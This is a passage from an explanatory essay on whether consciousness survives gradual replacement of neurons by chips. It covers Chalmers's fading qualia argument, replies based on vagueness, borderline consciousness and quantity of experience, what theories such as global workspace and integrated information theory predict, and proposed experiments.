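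Mogensen also doubts that the loss is sudden. The vivid steady state vanishes abruptly, but H still passes through every value on the way down. How quickly it falls depends on the unit of time, which the equation doesn't specify. If one unit is a hundredth of a second and a single replacement takes the brain just past the tipping point in the table, vividness would stay near 58% for about an hour, because H changes extremely slowly near its old steady value. It would then drop below 10% in about a third of a second. If one unit were a day, that last drop would take about a month. H would never reach exactly zero in either case, since the equation only brings it closer.

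So Chalmers is right that continuous laws don't produce a jump at any particular moment, but Sebastián and Martínez are also right that the eventual outcome can jump. People who find Joe implausible may accept a third of a second of dim experience because it is so short, but they would find a month of it no more plausible than Chalmers's original case.

Mogensen considers the view that consciousness requires a stable state, and so ends exactly where stability does, but points out that H can't be the quantity that has to be stable. If H measures vividness, any value above zero means that the person is having some experience, whether or not the value is stable. A supporter of the view would need to find some other quantity whose stability matters, and it isn't clear what that would be.

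L must also count only living neurons for replacement to lower it. If it counted every working unit, living or artificial, replacement would change neither L nor H. But counting only living neurons assumes that chips don't contribute to experience, which is the point in dispute. Sebastián and Martínez can assume this for the sake of argument, as Chalmers does, but then the equation can't be used as evidence that silicon lacks experience.

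The abrupt changes measured in living brains don't support a tipping point here either. Brain activity changed measurably when the breathing rhythm stopped or an anaesthetized mouse stopped responding. Perfect substitutes would keep all of that activity the same, so H would have to collapse without affecting a single spike.

The dependence on history makes this especially awkward. Two patients at f = 0.4 could have the same living neurons, the same chips and exactly the same physical brain state. If one had never gone above 0.4 and the other had reached 0.6 and come back, the first would have fairly vivid experience and the second would have none. In ordinary hysteresis, the two states differ physically, as an awake brain differs from an anaesthetized one. Here H would have to be an extra fact about a brain that its physical state does not determine, and most people who think consciousness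 depends on biology don't believe in such facts.

### No exact point of loss

Mogensen's own answer requires no new dynamics. It starts from the idea that a vivid experience simply is a certain pattern of activity across a brain, much as water is H₂O. On this view, a liquid that looked and behaved like water but had a different chemical make-up wouldn't be water, and likewise the same pattern in silicon wouldn't be an experience.

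What counts as brain activity is vague, though. On this view, "brain" means only tissue made of neurons, glia and the like, as Mogensen explained in an earlier version of the paper. Activity in a fully living brain therefore clearly counts, and activity in a box of chips clearly doesn't. If something is half neurons and half chips, there may be no answer to whether its activity counts.

Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, one tiny piece at a time. The shape never changes. At some stage, it becomes unclear whether a bronze of Aristotle is still on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of Plato. Likewise, the pattern of activity in Joe's brain is the one that goes with seeing vivid red and yellow shirts. No other pattern is present, so he isn't having a different experience, such as seeing pale pink. Either he has the full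 experience or he has none, and it is indeterminate which.

One standard treatment of vague words makes this more exact by considering every reasonable way of making a word precise. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose that reasonable definitions of a brain require anything from 30% to 70% of its neurons to be living. At f = 0.2, every definition is satisfied and the patient is conscious. At f = 0.8, none is, and the patient isn't. If the required percentages are spread evenly over the range, 75% of the definitions count the patient as having a brain at f = 0.4, 50% at f = 0.5 and 25% at f = 0.6. Philosophers who accept degrees of truth can say that "this patient is having a vivid experience" becomes less and less true, even though the experience it describes never becomes less vivid.

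Nobody can then truly say of any replacement that it ended the experience, because none does so on every definition. It is also no longer true that Joe is a conscious person who is wrong about what he is experiencing. He will still insist that he is definitely conscious, but Chalmers applies his claim about self-knowledge only to conscious beings and bases it on familiar cases. There are no agreed cases of borderline consciousness to show how well people in that state judge their own condition.

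This seems a good answer for someone who thinks that experience *is* brain activity. A pattern could stop being brain activity without any law of nature breaking down, just as a statue can stop being bronze. The answer works less well for someone who thinks, as Chalmers does, that experience is something beyond brain activity and that laws of nature connect the two. Such a law would have to determine what experience, if any, a half-silicon brain produces, and the outcome wouldn't obviously be vague just because our word "brain" is.

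### Bright socks in faint handwriting

Oddly, the standard treatment of vague words makes "Some replacement or other ended the experience" true on every precise definition, although it isn't true of any particular replacement that it ended the experience. Epistemicists think instead that vague words have exact boundaries that we can't discover, so on their view one particular replacement does end the experience. Mogensen therefore tries to show that a sudden end needn't be absurd.

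If you write the same sentence about someone's bright yellow socks over and over down a page, pressing less hard each time, the writing gets fainter until no sentence is left. But the last legible line still describes the socks as bright yellow, not a paler shade, and the next line describes nothing.

The sentence has a content (what it represents) and a vehicle (the marks on the paper). Mogensen suggests that, similarly, as chips replace neurons, the vehicle of experience degrades while its content stays the same, until too little of the vehicle is left to carry any content. Joe's experience may therefore fade only in its vehicle, as handwriting does, so the shirts would look as bright to him as ever.

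If so, it would not be surprising that Joe didn't notice. When people try to attend to their experience of a blue sky, they mostly attend to the blueness of the sky. We seem to have little or no access to features of experience beyond what it represents. It would be baffling if Joe saw pink and believed he saw red, but not if he failed to detect a change in the vehicle.

The analogy shows that bright content can vanish in one small step without any mystery, but it is less helpful on why the step should happen. A sentence disappears when its marks can no longer be read. Joe's brain keeps working throughout, and its pattern of activity is as strong at the end as it was at the start. Only the share of living tissue has shrunk. Someone who already thinks that living tissue matters will count this as degrading the vehicle, but the analogy gives nobody else a reason to.

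### Replacing all the visual neurons first

The order of replacement hasn't mattered so far, but surgeons could replace all the visual neurons first, as in the earlier case that resembled Anton syndrome. If experience is brain activity, Joe would seem to be clearly conscious but wrong in believing that he could see. Nothing about that is indeterminate, so Chalmers's argument would apply again.

To avoid this, Mogensen needs a form of holism on which each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to a pattern that spans the whole brain. On this view, the neurons that handle hearing don't produce conscious hearing by themselves. Joe has the entire experience, including the colours, if the overall pattern still counts as brain activity, and none of it otherwise.

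Mogensen argues that holism allows someone to lose their sight and keep their hearing. When damage to the visual cortex makes someone blind, the rest of the brain forms an overall pattern that contains no visual information. Joe's overall pattern still contains visual information, because the chips supply it. Since the two patterns differ, the blind person's experience can differ from Joe's.

On this view, if the visual neurons replaced in Joe's brain are a small enough share of the whole, the pattern is still clearly brain activity, and he sees red as vividly as anyone. Silicon can therefore take part in a vivid experience as long as most of the pattern is living. So even if we somehow knew that patients with artificial visual cortices had normal visual experience, that would give us no evidence that a brain made only of chips would have any.

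The replaced fraction, f, would also be a poor guide to where the doubtful range begins. The cerebellum contains a large share of the brain's neurons, but most researchers think it contributes little to experience. By replacing the cerebellum first, surgeons could perhaps bring f close to 0.8 without replacing much of the relevant pattern.

Supporters of holism argue that it explains why everything a person experiences at one moment seems to belong to a single overall experience. Holism also fits theories on which a state becomes conscious when information is shared widely across the brain. Chalmers himself accepts holism, with some caveats. However, the neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that activity confined to areas at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience. If he is right, experience could be built from parts that are each conscious by themselves.

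Mogensen turns this disagreement into a dilemma for Chalmers. If holism is true, the vagueness reply works. If holism is false because Lamme is right, local activity could produce an experience that the rest of the brain can't report. Healthy people might then often be wrong about their experience, which undermines Chalmers's claim about self-knowledge. Mogensen admits that Chalmers may have a way out, because one can reject holism for reasons unrelated to Lamme's theory. In the earlier version, Mogensen called the reliance on holism the reply's greatest weakness. That seems right, because the vagueness of "brain activity" is hard to deny, whereas much evidence could still count against holism.

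### Can consciousness have borderline cases?

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find borderline consciousness hard to accept. It seems that there is either something it is like to be Joe, however slight, or nothing, just as a dim light is still on and a flickering light is either on or off at any moment.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, defends borderline cases by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Either nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious things, or there are cases in between. Few people accept that nothing is conscious or that every electron is, so the remaining options are a sharp line or borderline cases.

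A sharp line between being conscious and not fits badly with most scientific theories of consciousness, because the things they appeal to come in degrees. For example, if consciousness depends on sharing information across the brain, it is hard to say exactly how much sharing is enough, or for how long. Evolution raises the same difficulty. *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021) describes a view on which experience is what it feels like to be a system that senses, remembers and acts. If these abilities evolved gradually, it is natural to think that experience did too.

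Consciousness might switch on suddenly while its basis changes gradually, the way cooling water suddenly freezes. Schwitzgebel notes that even freezing water passes through intermediate states when examined closely. More importantly, many of water's properties change together when it freezes. Falling asleep and going under anaesthesia involve some rapid changes, but these don't all happen together, and people sometimes still have experiences after them. A defender of the sharp line could say that consciousness switches on abruptly while nothing else important changes, but then consciousness would make almost no difference to what anyone thinks or does.

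Schwitzgebel considers another way to keep the line sharp, which is to make the first step into consciousness tiny. Having one penny is definitely different from having no money, even though a penny doesn't buy much. Similarly, a visual field might shrink to a single grey dot and then disappear. But it is hard to find a creature with so little experience. A lizard has complex eyesight, so if it sees anything consciously, it presumably sees more than a dot. Ants and snails also sense far more than the minimum, and the search for a minimal case soon reaches things as simple as thermostats.

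Schwitzgebel thinks that the demand to imagine a borderline case of consciousness contradicts itself. To imagine a state from the inside is to imagine what it is like, but a state that is definitely like something isn't borderline. Our failure to imagine a borderline case therefore doesn't show that there are none, just as a schoolchild's failure to picture 3i sheep doesn't show a flaw in imaginary numbers.

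The philosopher Michael Antony makes the complaint more precise. Anyone who understands "bald" can imagine a series of people with less and less hair, including some doubtful cases. Nobody can imagine such a series for "conscious", because nothing varies in the way that the amount of hair does. Schwitzgebel replies that this may only show that we don't fully understand consciousness. In 1500, people might have thought that metals ranged smoothly from lead to gold and that a sharp line separated living from non-living things. They would have been wrong about both, but their words would still have referred to real things.

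Schwitzgebel's argument makes it hard to dismiss Mogensen's answer by claiming that consciousness is never borderline, but it doesn't show that Joe is a borderline case. Joe has all the abilities that go with clear consciousness, while someone drifting into sleep, or an animal with a very simple nervous system, lacks some of them. If consciousness depends only on function, Joe is as clear a case as Dave, and he is borderline only if what he is made of also matters.

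David Papineau proposes a kind of indeterminacy that would affect Robot too. Suppose that people had a word for whale oil, and traders then introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked the same. The old word would apply to the new product if it meant anything with that look and use, but not if it meant a particular substance. Past usage may not settle which it meant. Papineau thinks that past usage may likewise not settle whether "conscious" refers to a biological property or a functional one, since the two have always occurred together. There might then be no answer to whether consciousness remains, even at f = 1. Schwitzgebel disagrees, because he thinks "conscious" refers to an obvious property that our experiences share, even if we don't know what that property consists in. It is also hard to believe that whether Robot is in pain could be a question about how to use a word.

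### Less of the same experience

People who reject both holism and borderline cases can still say that the amount of experience shrinks. In *The partial brain thought experiment*, Mallah imagines removing parts of a brain without replacing them. Something at the cut edges gives the remaining neurons exactly the signals they would have received, so they carry on as before. As the brain gets smaller, it seems clear that consciousness can neither stay the same nor vanish all at once, so Mallah concludes that it becomes more and more partial.

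For example, an intact brain works out that 23 plus 45 equals 68. A partial brain might handle only the tens, and know that twenty-something plus forty-something is sixty-something and that there was nothing to carry. It does not know that anything is missing. Similarly, a brain that had lost its visual parts would go on believing it could see.

Mallah thinks opponents of Chalmers could describe Joe this way, with only the living part of his brain contributing to experience. Joe would still be wrong about his experience, but this would be easier to accept, because even people who think only function matters must explain the partial brain. Chalmers could answer that a partial brain has lost some function and so isn't an unimpaired mind. The strength of this answer depends on what supplies the signals at the partial brain's edges. If it is a device that would respond correctly whatever happened,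 the device is a substitute and the brain isn't partial. If it is a recording, the brain would go wrong as soon as events departed from the recording, which is a real impairment.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, suggests that experience could shrink without losing any of its content. He first argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. Otherwise, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, which is hard to believe. So experience has a quantity (the number of times it occurs) as well as a quality (what it is like).

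Bostrom then argues that the quantity needn't be a whole number. Suppose a computer runs a conscious mind, and each of its components gives the correct output 99% of the time. A run of 1,000 operations would be free of errors about once in 23,000 attempts. If the components were perfectly reliable, an error-free run would carry out the program, but if they were completely random, it would only imitate the program by chance. Bostrom finds a sharp cut-off between these cases implausible. The content of the experience doesn't change, because the computer goes through the same states on every error-free run. Bostrom concludes that the quantity falls smoothly as the components become less reliable, so a machine might produce, say, 0.85 of a mind.

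If Joe's experience faded like this, he would still see bright red but have less of that experience, so he would not be mistaken about its quality. This kind of fading also avoids a worry that Schwitzgebel raises in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* about Chalmers's description of Joe, which is that an experience of pink seems to be a different experience from one of red, not a smaller amount of experience.

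Mogensen objects that Bostrom needs to say what happens at the end of the series. If the quality of experience stays the same however far its quantity falls, and the quantity never reaches zero, Robot is conscious. If the quantity reaches zero at the last step, a vivid experience suddenly disappears, which Bostrom, like Chalmers, finds implausible.

Bostrom could perhaps accept the last step. When a singer lets a held note fade, the pitch stays the same until the sound is gone. The pitch then goes from definite to non-existent, but nobody thinks this requires a jump in the laws of nature, because the loudness had already fallen almost to nothing.

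A more serious difficulty is that there is no obvious reason for the quantity of Joe's experience to fall. In Bostrom's example, it falls because the components become less reliable, but Joe's chips are exact substitutes, so they are as reliable as the neurons they replaced. Anyone who claims that the quantity still falls must assume that each chip contributes less than a neuron simply because of what it is made of. If reliability were all that mattered, replacing noisy neurons with quieter chips might even give Joe slightly more experience than Dave.

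## What do theories of consciousness predict, and could an experiment decide between them?

Anyone who thinks a chip contributes less to experience than the neuron it replaced has to say what the chip lacks. Scientific theories of consciousness suggest some answers. But most of the evidence for these theories comes from living people, so applying them to a partly artificial brain takes some extrapolation, and supporters of the same theory can disagree about the result.

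### Global workspace and other functional theories

According to global workspace theory, most of what the brain does is unconscious. People become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for memory, planning, speech and other systems to use it. The broadcast begins with ignition, a sudden, self-sustaining surge of activity across distant brain areas. Klatzmann and Doerig give as an example of a testable claim that people should see a target if ignition occurs and miss it if ignition doesn't.

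Other theories tie consciousness to different functions. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, mentions higher-order theories, on which a state is conscious if another state represents it in the right way. On attention schema theory, consciousness comes from the brain's model of how it controls its own attention. If the substitutes are exact, every function survives, so all of these theories predict that experience stays the same at small f, intermediate f and f = 1.

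Workspace theory predicts that inexact substitutes would impair experience once the workspace had trouble igniting. Ignition requires many neurons to excite one another, so it might fail abruptly, like the cultured networks in which each neuron needed a minimum number of active inputs. Weak signals would probably fail first. A patient who could once see a word flashed for 50 milliseconds might need 80, then 200, and finally miss even a word that stayed on the screen. Unlike Joe, this patient would say that words had become harder to see, and tests would confirm it.

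The theory doesn't imply any particular value of f at which this would happen. Faulty devices throughout the cerebellum might never stop ignition, while a much smaller number could stop it if they replaced the neurons that link distant areas of cortex.

Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, points out that workspace theory also has a version that defines the workspace in neurobiological terms. If neurons are part of the definition, a silicon workspace could ignite perfectly and still not produce experience. Ignition experiments can't settle which version is right, because every workspace anyone has tested was made of neurons. Saad notes that Stanislas Dehaene, one of the main developers of the neuronal version, nevertheless seems open to conscious machines.

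### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, is about physical cause and effect. Its measure, Φ (phi), is roughly how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. To calculate Φ, one imagines cutting the system in two where the cut would matter least. Φ depends on how much that cut changes what the system's present state implies about its past and future states. If some cut changes nothing, Φ is zero.

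Two systems can do the same job and still differ in Φ. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, describes how a network with feedback loops can have a positive Φ, while a larger network without loops produces the same outputs with a Φ of zero. According to IIT, only the network with loops has any experience.

The theory therefore makes two different predictions about a brain at f = 1. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, hold that a digital computer would experience "next to nothing" even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain. Because each transistor depends directly on only a few others, Tononi and Koch expect the computer to break up into many tiny systems with very low Φ, whatever program it runs.

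Neuron-like chips could be different because they may be physically integrated much as a brain is. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that artificial neurons in neuromorphic hardware can each keep their own time, and that the hardware can combine memory with processing. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), which defends IIT, denies that the theory presupposes a biological basis for consciousness. If each neuron's chip had matching physical connections to its neighbours, IIT would predict no change at any f. But engineering shortcuts might change those connections. Chips that save wire by sending one another addresses could have a much lower Φ than chips with separate wires, even if they produced identical spikes.

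Shanahan imagines gradually replacing a brain's neurons with simulations on a conventional computer. Tiny devices send each replaced neuron's inputs to the computer and bring back its output, and connections between simulated neurons move into the computer too. He takes IIT to predict that Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, would fall gradually as more neurons were replaced, and that experience would fade with it.

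That is probably too simple, because IIT also has an exclusion rule. If several overlapping systems each have some Φ, only the one with the most is conscious. A small change can therefore switch consciousness from one system to another.

For example, suppose a brain has two halves of 1,000 neurons each, joined only by ten relay neurons. Each half has a Φ of 6.5 by itself. The whole brain has a Φ of 10, which falls by 1 whenever a signal between the halves starts to travel through an outside computer instead of a living relay. (These numbers are made up, and the real calculation is far more complicated.)

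| Relays replaced | Φ of the whole | Φ of each half | What is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.5 | The whole brain |
| 3 | 7 | 6.5 | The whole brain |
| 4 | 6 | 6.5 | Each half separately |

The fourth replacement turns one conscious subject into two, although f is only about 0.002. Both halves still receive the same signals as before. If the left half controls speech, it will incorrectly continue to describe the entire scene as a single experience.

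Tononi and Koch make a similar prediction about real brains. They expect that if the fibres between the two hemispheres gradually became less effective, one mind would suddenly split into two. They cite patients whose surgeons had cut these fibres to treat epilepsy. Such patients are usually said to have two separate streams of consciousness. But Yair Pinto's team tested two of these patients over several years, and the results, described in the British magazine The Psychologist, suggest that each patient's consciousness was still unified. This counts somewhat against the prediction, though two patients are a small sample and some deeper connections between the hemispheres survive the operation.

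IIT even implies that experience can change when activity doesn't. A neuron that is silent but able to fire still contributes to experience, because its silence carries information about what happened before and what will happen next. Disabling the neuron, or replacing it with a dummy that can't fire, would end that contribution. The patient's experience should then change slightly, even during a period when the original neuron would have stayed silent.

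### Why many researchers reject IIT

The best evidence for IIT comes from experiments that deliver a magnetic pulse to the cortex and record the electrical response. In conscious people, the response is widespread and varied, but in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it becomes local or uniform. Tononi and Koch report that an index based on this response had fallen in every person tested who had lost consciousness. But these people had also lost many other functions, so a workspace theorist can explain the same results.

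IIT's conclusion that conventional computers can't be conscious is also less certain than it sounds. Tononi and Koch accept that nobody can calculate Φ precisely for a realistic system. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Chalmers has publicly asked for an explanation of why, on IIT, a standard computer design rules out consciousness.

Shanahan's main objection is about self-knowledge. He imagines surgeons secretly replacing Tononi's brain with a simulation that still insists that it is conscious and that IIT is true. Tononi would have to say that the simulation is wrong about being conscious. But the brain's Φ doesn't cause either of them to say that they are conscious, since neither has measured it. Shanahan then asks whether a supporter of IIT would accept $10,000 to be tortured while running as a simulation, with the memory erased before the living brain took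 over again. If IIT is right, the simulation would feel nothing, so the supporter should accept, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would.

Their refusal might only show that they aren't certain of the theory, and $10,000 isn't much compensation for even a small risk of torture. The point about self-knowledge is stronger, but as Shanahan admits, it also affects functional theories, because people don't examine their brain's functional organization before saying they are conscious either.

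### Which biological property matters?

Seth, Block and Godfrey-Smith all think that biology may matter to consciousness, but they emphasize different properties.

Seth argues that experience is tied to self-maintenance, the process by which living things continually rebuild their own material and keep up the boundary between themselves and their surroundings. On this view, the brain's predictions evolved largely to keep the body alive, and the link between experience and self-maintenance extends down to the metabolism of single cells. For example, Seth cites evidence that some spikes protect a neuron from a build-up of harmful chemicals. A chip could copy those spikes without needing them to stay alive.

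A patient with a few chips is still a living organism with a mostly living brain, so Seth's view allows that patient to be conscious. Seth gives no fraction at which this would stop being true. If every neuron were replaced (f = 1), the patient's heart and liver would still be alive, but on Seth's view experience would probably be gone. Seth also concludes that a conscious AI would have to be alive in some relevant sense. It might not have to be carbon-based, so substitutes that rebuilt and maintained themselves might support experience.

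Block is interested in the biological mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations. Klatzmann and Doerig illustrate the distinction between a computation and its mechanism with an AND gate, a device that gives an output only if both of its inputs are on. An AND gate built from water pipes computes the same thing as one built from electrical circuits. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology*, a blog post about a 2025 paper by Block, describes his argument that researchers have neglected the possibility that consciousness depends on the biological mechanisms.

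One property that Block has suggested is the constant conversion between electrical and chemical signals in nervous systems. Godfrey-Smith thinks this conversion may have evolved for more ordinary reasons, since a purely chemical brain would be slow and a purely electrical one might not rewire itself easily through experience. He doesn't yet see how the conversion would help to explain conscious experience.

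If Block's suggestion is right, a partly artificial brain could still be conscious because its living neurons would keep converting signals, but a brain made entirely of ordinary electronic chips would not be. A device that released and detected neurotransmitters might have the relevant property without being alive, though, so this view doesn't clearly rule out consciousness at f = 1.

Godfrey-Smith proposes that experience depends on connections between neurons together with large-scale electrical rhythms. Some of the evidence comes from the fly experiments in which a brain rhythm matched the flicker of the object the fly was attending to. Flies normally prefer the larger of two objects, but when researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller one more attractive, the rhythm tended to synchronize with the smaller one. This links the rhythm to attention, though it doesn't show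 that flies have experiences or that the rhythm produces them. Block has asked why flickering electric lights don't have obvious effects on our experience if these rhythms matter so much, and Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question.

Of the three, Godfrey-Smith is the clearest about mixed brains. He thinks hybrids of neurons and artificial parts may be conscious if they have "enough on the neural side", and he doubts there is a sharp line. If every neuron were replaced (f = 1), he thinks ordinary chips would not be enough, but hardware with similar large-scale activity might be, and it might not have to be alive.

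Saad's work helps to separate the question of full replacement from that of partial replacement, which these views can conflate. One could hold that every experience depends entirely on biological states, so that a silicon visual cortex could contribute nothing to visual experience. Or one could hold the hybrid view that an experience needs some biological basis but can also depend partly on something else, such as silicon. Both views imply that nothing is conscious once all the biology is gone (f = 1), but they can still disagree about what happens at f = 0.2.

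### Asking the patient

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed testing chips on a volunteer. Surgeons would temporarily suppress a small part of the volunteer's brain while a chip took over its function, and the volunteer would check whether any experience was missing. If nothing was missing, the surgeons would move on to the next part. Schneider counts success as good evidence that the chips support consciousness. One failure might only mean that the chip was badly made, so it would take a long series of failures to suggest that silicon itself was the problem.

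Udell and Schwitzgebel, in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, object that the test won't persuade the people who need persuading. As with Joe, a chip that works well produces the same sincere report whether or not any experience is missing. Anyone who distrusts a fully silicon brain's report has the same reason to distrust the volunteer's.

This seems right if the volunteer passes, but some failures would be more informative. Schneider doesn't expect chips to match neurons at the finest scale, so the volunteer's reports could change. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual cortex, can point to objects that they say they can't see. If chips in the visual cortex repeatedly produced something similar, they would seem to lack something that matters to experience. But the changed reports would also mean that the chips had changed some function, so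 the result wouldn't show that the material itself mattered.

*Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis* (Watanabe, 2014) proposes replacing much more tissue at once. Each hemisphere mainly handles the opposite half of the visual field, but people see a single scene. Watanabe would join a living hemisphere to an artificial one, let them exchange only the kinds of signals that hemispheres normally exchange, and ask whether the person experiences the artificial hemisphere's half of the scene. According to Watanabe, the person could experience that half in detail only if the artificial hemisphere itself produced consciousness.

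Replacing a hemisphere would bring f to about 0.1. According to the University of Tokyo page on the project, surgeons would build the interface by cutting the three bundles of fibres between the hemispheres and inserting a double-sided sheet of electrodes, coated with living tissue for the cut fibres to grow onto. The largest bundle has about 3,000 times as many fibres as the 2025 brain chip has electrodes (65,536).

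Watanabe's test has an advantage over Schneider's because an entire living hemisphere remains to judge the result. But Udell and Schwitzgebel's objection applies here too, because an exact artificial hemisphere, conscious or not, would send the living one the same signals. Watanabe also assumes that split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness, which Pinto's results call into question.

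The test might work better for comparing theories about how the brain produces vision. Researchers could build several artificial hemispheres that all recognize objects but use different internal processes. If people reported seeing the whole scene with one of these hemispheres but not the others, we would have some evidence about which processes matter.

### Electrodes that make blind people see light

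A much simpler version of this situation already exists. Klatzmann and Doerig cite a 2021 study in which Eduardo Fernández and colleagues placed 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a woman who had been blind for 16 years. When they passed current through the electrodes, she reported seeing spots of light, and with several electrodes active she could recognize some letters. In 2020 a team that included Fernández used about a thousand electrodes to let monkeys recognize simple shapes.

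Klatzmann and Doerig argue that anyone who thinks consciousness depends on biological material itself must doubt the woman's reports, because an artificial device was involved. That seems too strong, because the electrodes replaced no neurons, so f was zero, and living cortex responded to the current. A biological theorist can say that the living cortex produced the experience, much as it does when light enters a healthy eye. The study is good evidence that artificial input can lead to experience, but it provides very little evidence about whether artificial cortex could produce it.

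Their worry would apply to a device that took over the work of the cortex. The main evidence that the patient could see would then be the patient's own report, and a biological theorist might have to reject that report however consistent it was.

### Can an experiment test whether biology matters?

Klatzmann and Doerig divide biological views into two types. On a Type A view, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does but would still lack consciousness. On a Type B view, biology matters because it can process information in ways that other materials can't. Every biological view must be one type or the other, although they say it isn't always clear which.

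This distinction corresponds to the two claims about replacement. Someone with a Type B view rejects the feasibility claim because they think silicon couldn't do everything the brain does, so they should expect the patient's behaviour or reports to change as f rises. Someone with a Type A view can accept the feasibility claim but denies that consciousness would survive.

The argument against testing a Type A view is that no experimental result could support it. On such a view, a chip could remove a patient's consciousness without changing the patient's reports or other behaviour. But all tests of consciousness ultimately depend on reports or other behaviour, including tests that use brain activity, because researchers had to check those measures against behaviour. Critics of IIT make the same objection, known as the unfolding argument, about pairs of networks that behave identically but differ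 in Φ.

Type B views can be tested, but Klatzmann and Doerig think supporters of these views still have to show that some property is both unique to biology and important to consciousness. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their dendrites, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't do this too. Other researchers have identified properties that machines may be unable to copy, but haven't shown that consciousness depends on them.

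Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness*, draws a similar distinction and thinks we can't rule out either kind of view. He doubts views like Type B because most leading candidates for what consciousness requires, such as a global workspace or self-monitoring, seem like things computers could eventually have. He objects that views like Type A leave consciousness with no important psychological role, because they allow two creatures to learn, plan and talk about themselves equally well when only one is conscious.

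### An untestable view may still be true

Klatzmann and Doerig accept that a Type A view could be true, but they criticize it as "scientifically inert", or not useful to researchers. If exact chips did end experience, the patient would still lose it, even though we couldn't detect the loss.

Experiments with exact chips can't favour the functional view over a Type A view either. The functional view holds that exact chips would preserve consciousness and a Type A view holds that they would end it, but both predict the same reports at every f. Supporters of the functional view therefore need other arguments, such as its simplicity or the implausibility of Joe.

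A Type A view might still get indirect support. Physicists accept some claims about the inside of black holes, although nobody outside can check them, because the claims follow from a theory that has passed many other tests. Perhaps a biological theory could become similarly credible by explaining sleep, anaesthesia and brain damage. But it would have to explain them better than a functional theory does, and it is hard to see how it could, because biology and function nearly always change together in living brains.

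Good but inexact substitutes would be more useful for testing theories than perfect ones. Suppose one device reproduced the spikes in a region but not its slow electrical rhythms, and another reproduced both but delayed signals to distant areas. If the first disrupted attention and visual experience and the second didn't, that would favour Godfrey-Smith's theory over workspace theory. The opposite result would favour workspace theory. Either result would help show what human consciousness depends on, but neither could show whether an exact chip would feel anything.

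The table assumes that the substitutes preserve behaviour, except where a theory implies that they couldn't or an entry mentions a failure. The biological theorists give no precise thresholds, so their rows are partly inference.

| Theory | Small f | Intermediate f | f = 1 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | No change | No change unless ignition starts to fail | Conscious if the workspace still works | People reliably see targets without ignition, or miss them despite it |
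| Other functional theories | No change | No change while the relevant function survives | Conscious | Experience stays normal when the relevant function is lost |
| IIT, with a conventional computer | Slight fading, or a sudden split | Fading, with possible sudden shifts in what is conscious | Almost no experience | One unified mind in a brain whose halves each have a higher Φ than the whole |
| IIT, with neuron-like chips and matching connections | No change | No change | Conscious | The same observation, or loss of consciousness with no fall in Φ |
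| Seth: self-maintenance | Conscious | Uncertain | Probably not conscious, unless the substitutes are in some sense alive | Experience stays normal when the brain stops regulating the body |
| Block: electrochemical signalling | Conscious, perhaps with something missing | Conscious to some extent | Not conscious with purely electronic chips | No report could, if the property makes no difference to function |
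| Godfrey-Smith: large-scale dynamics | Little change | Gradual change; conscious if enough is neural | Not conscious with ordinary chips; possibly with more brain-like hardware | Attention and reported experience stay normal after the large-scale rhythms disappear |
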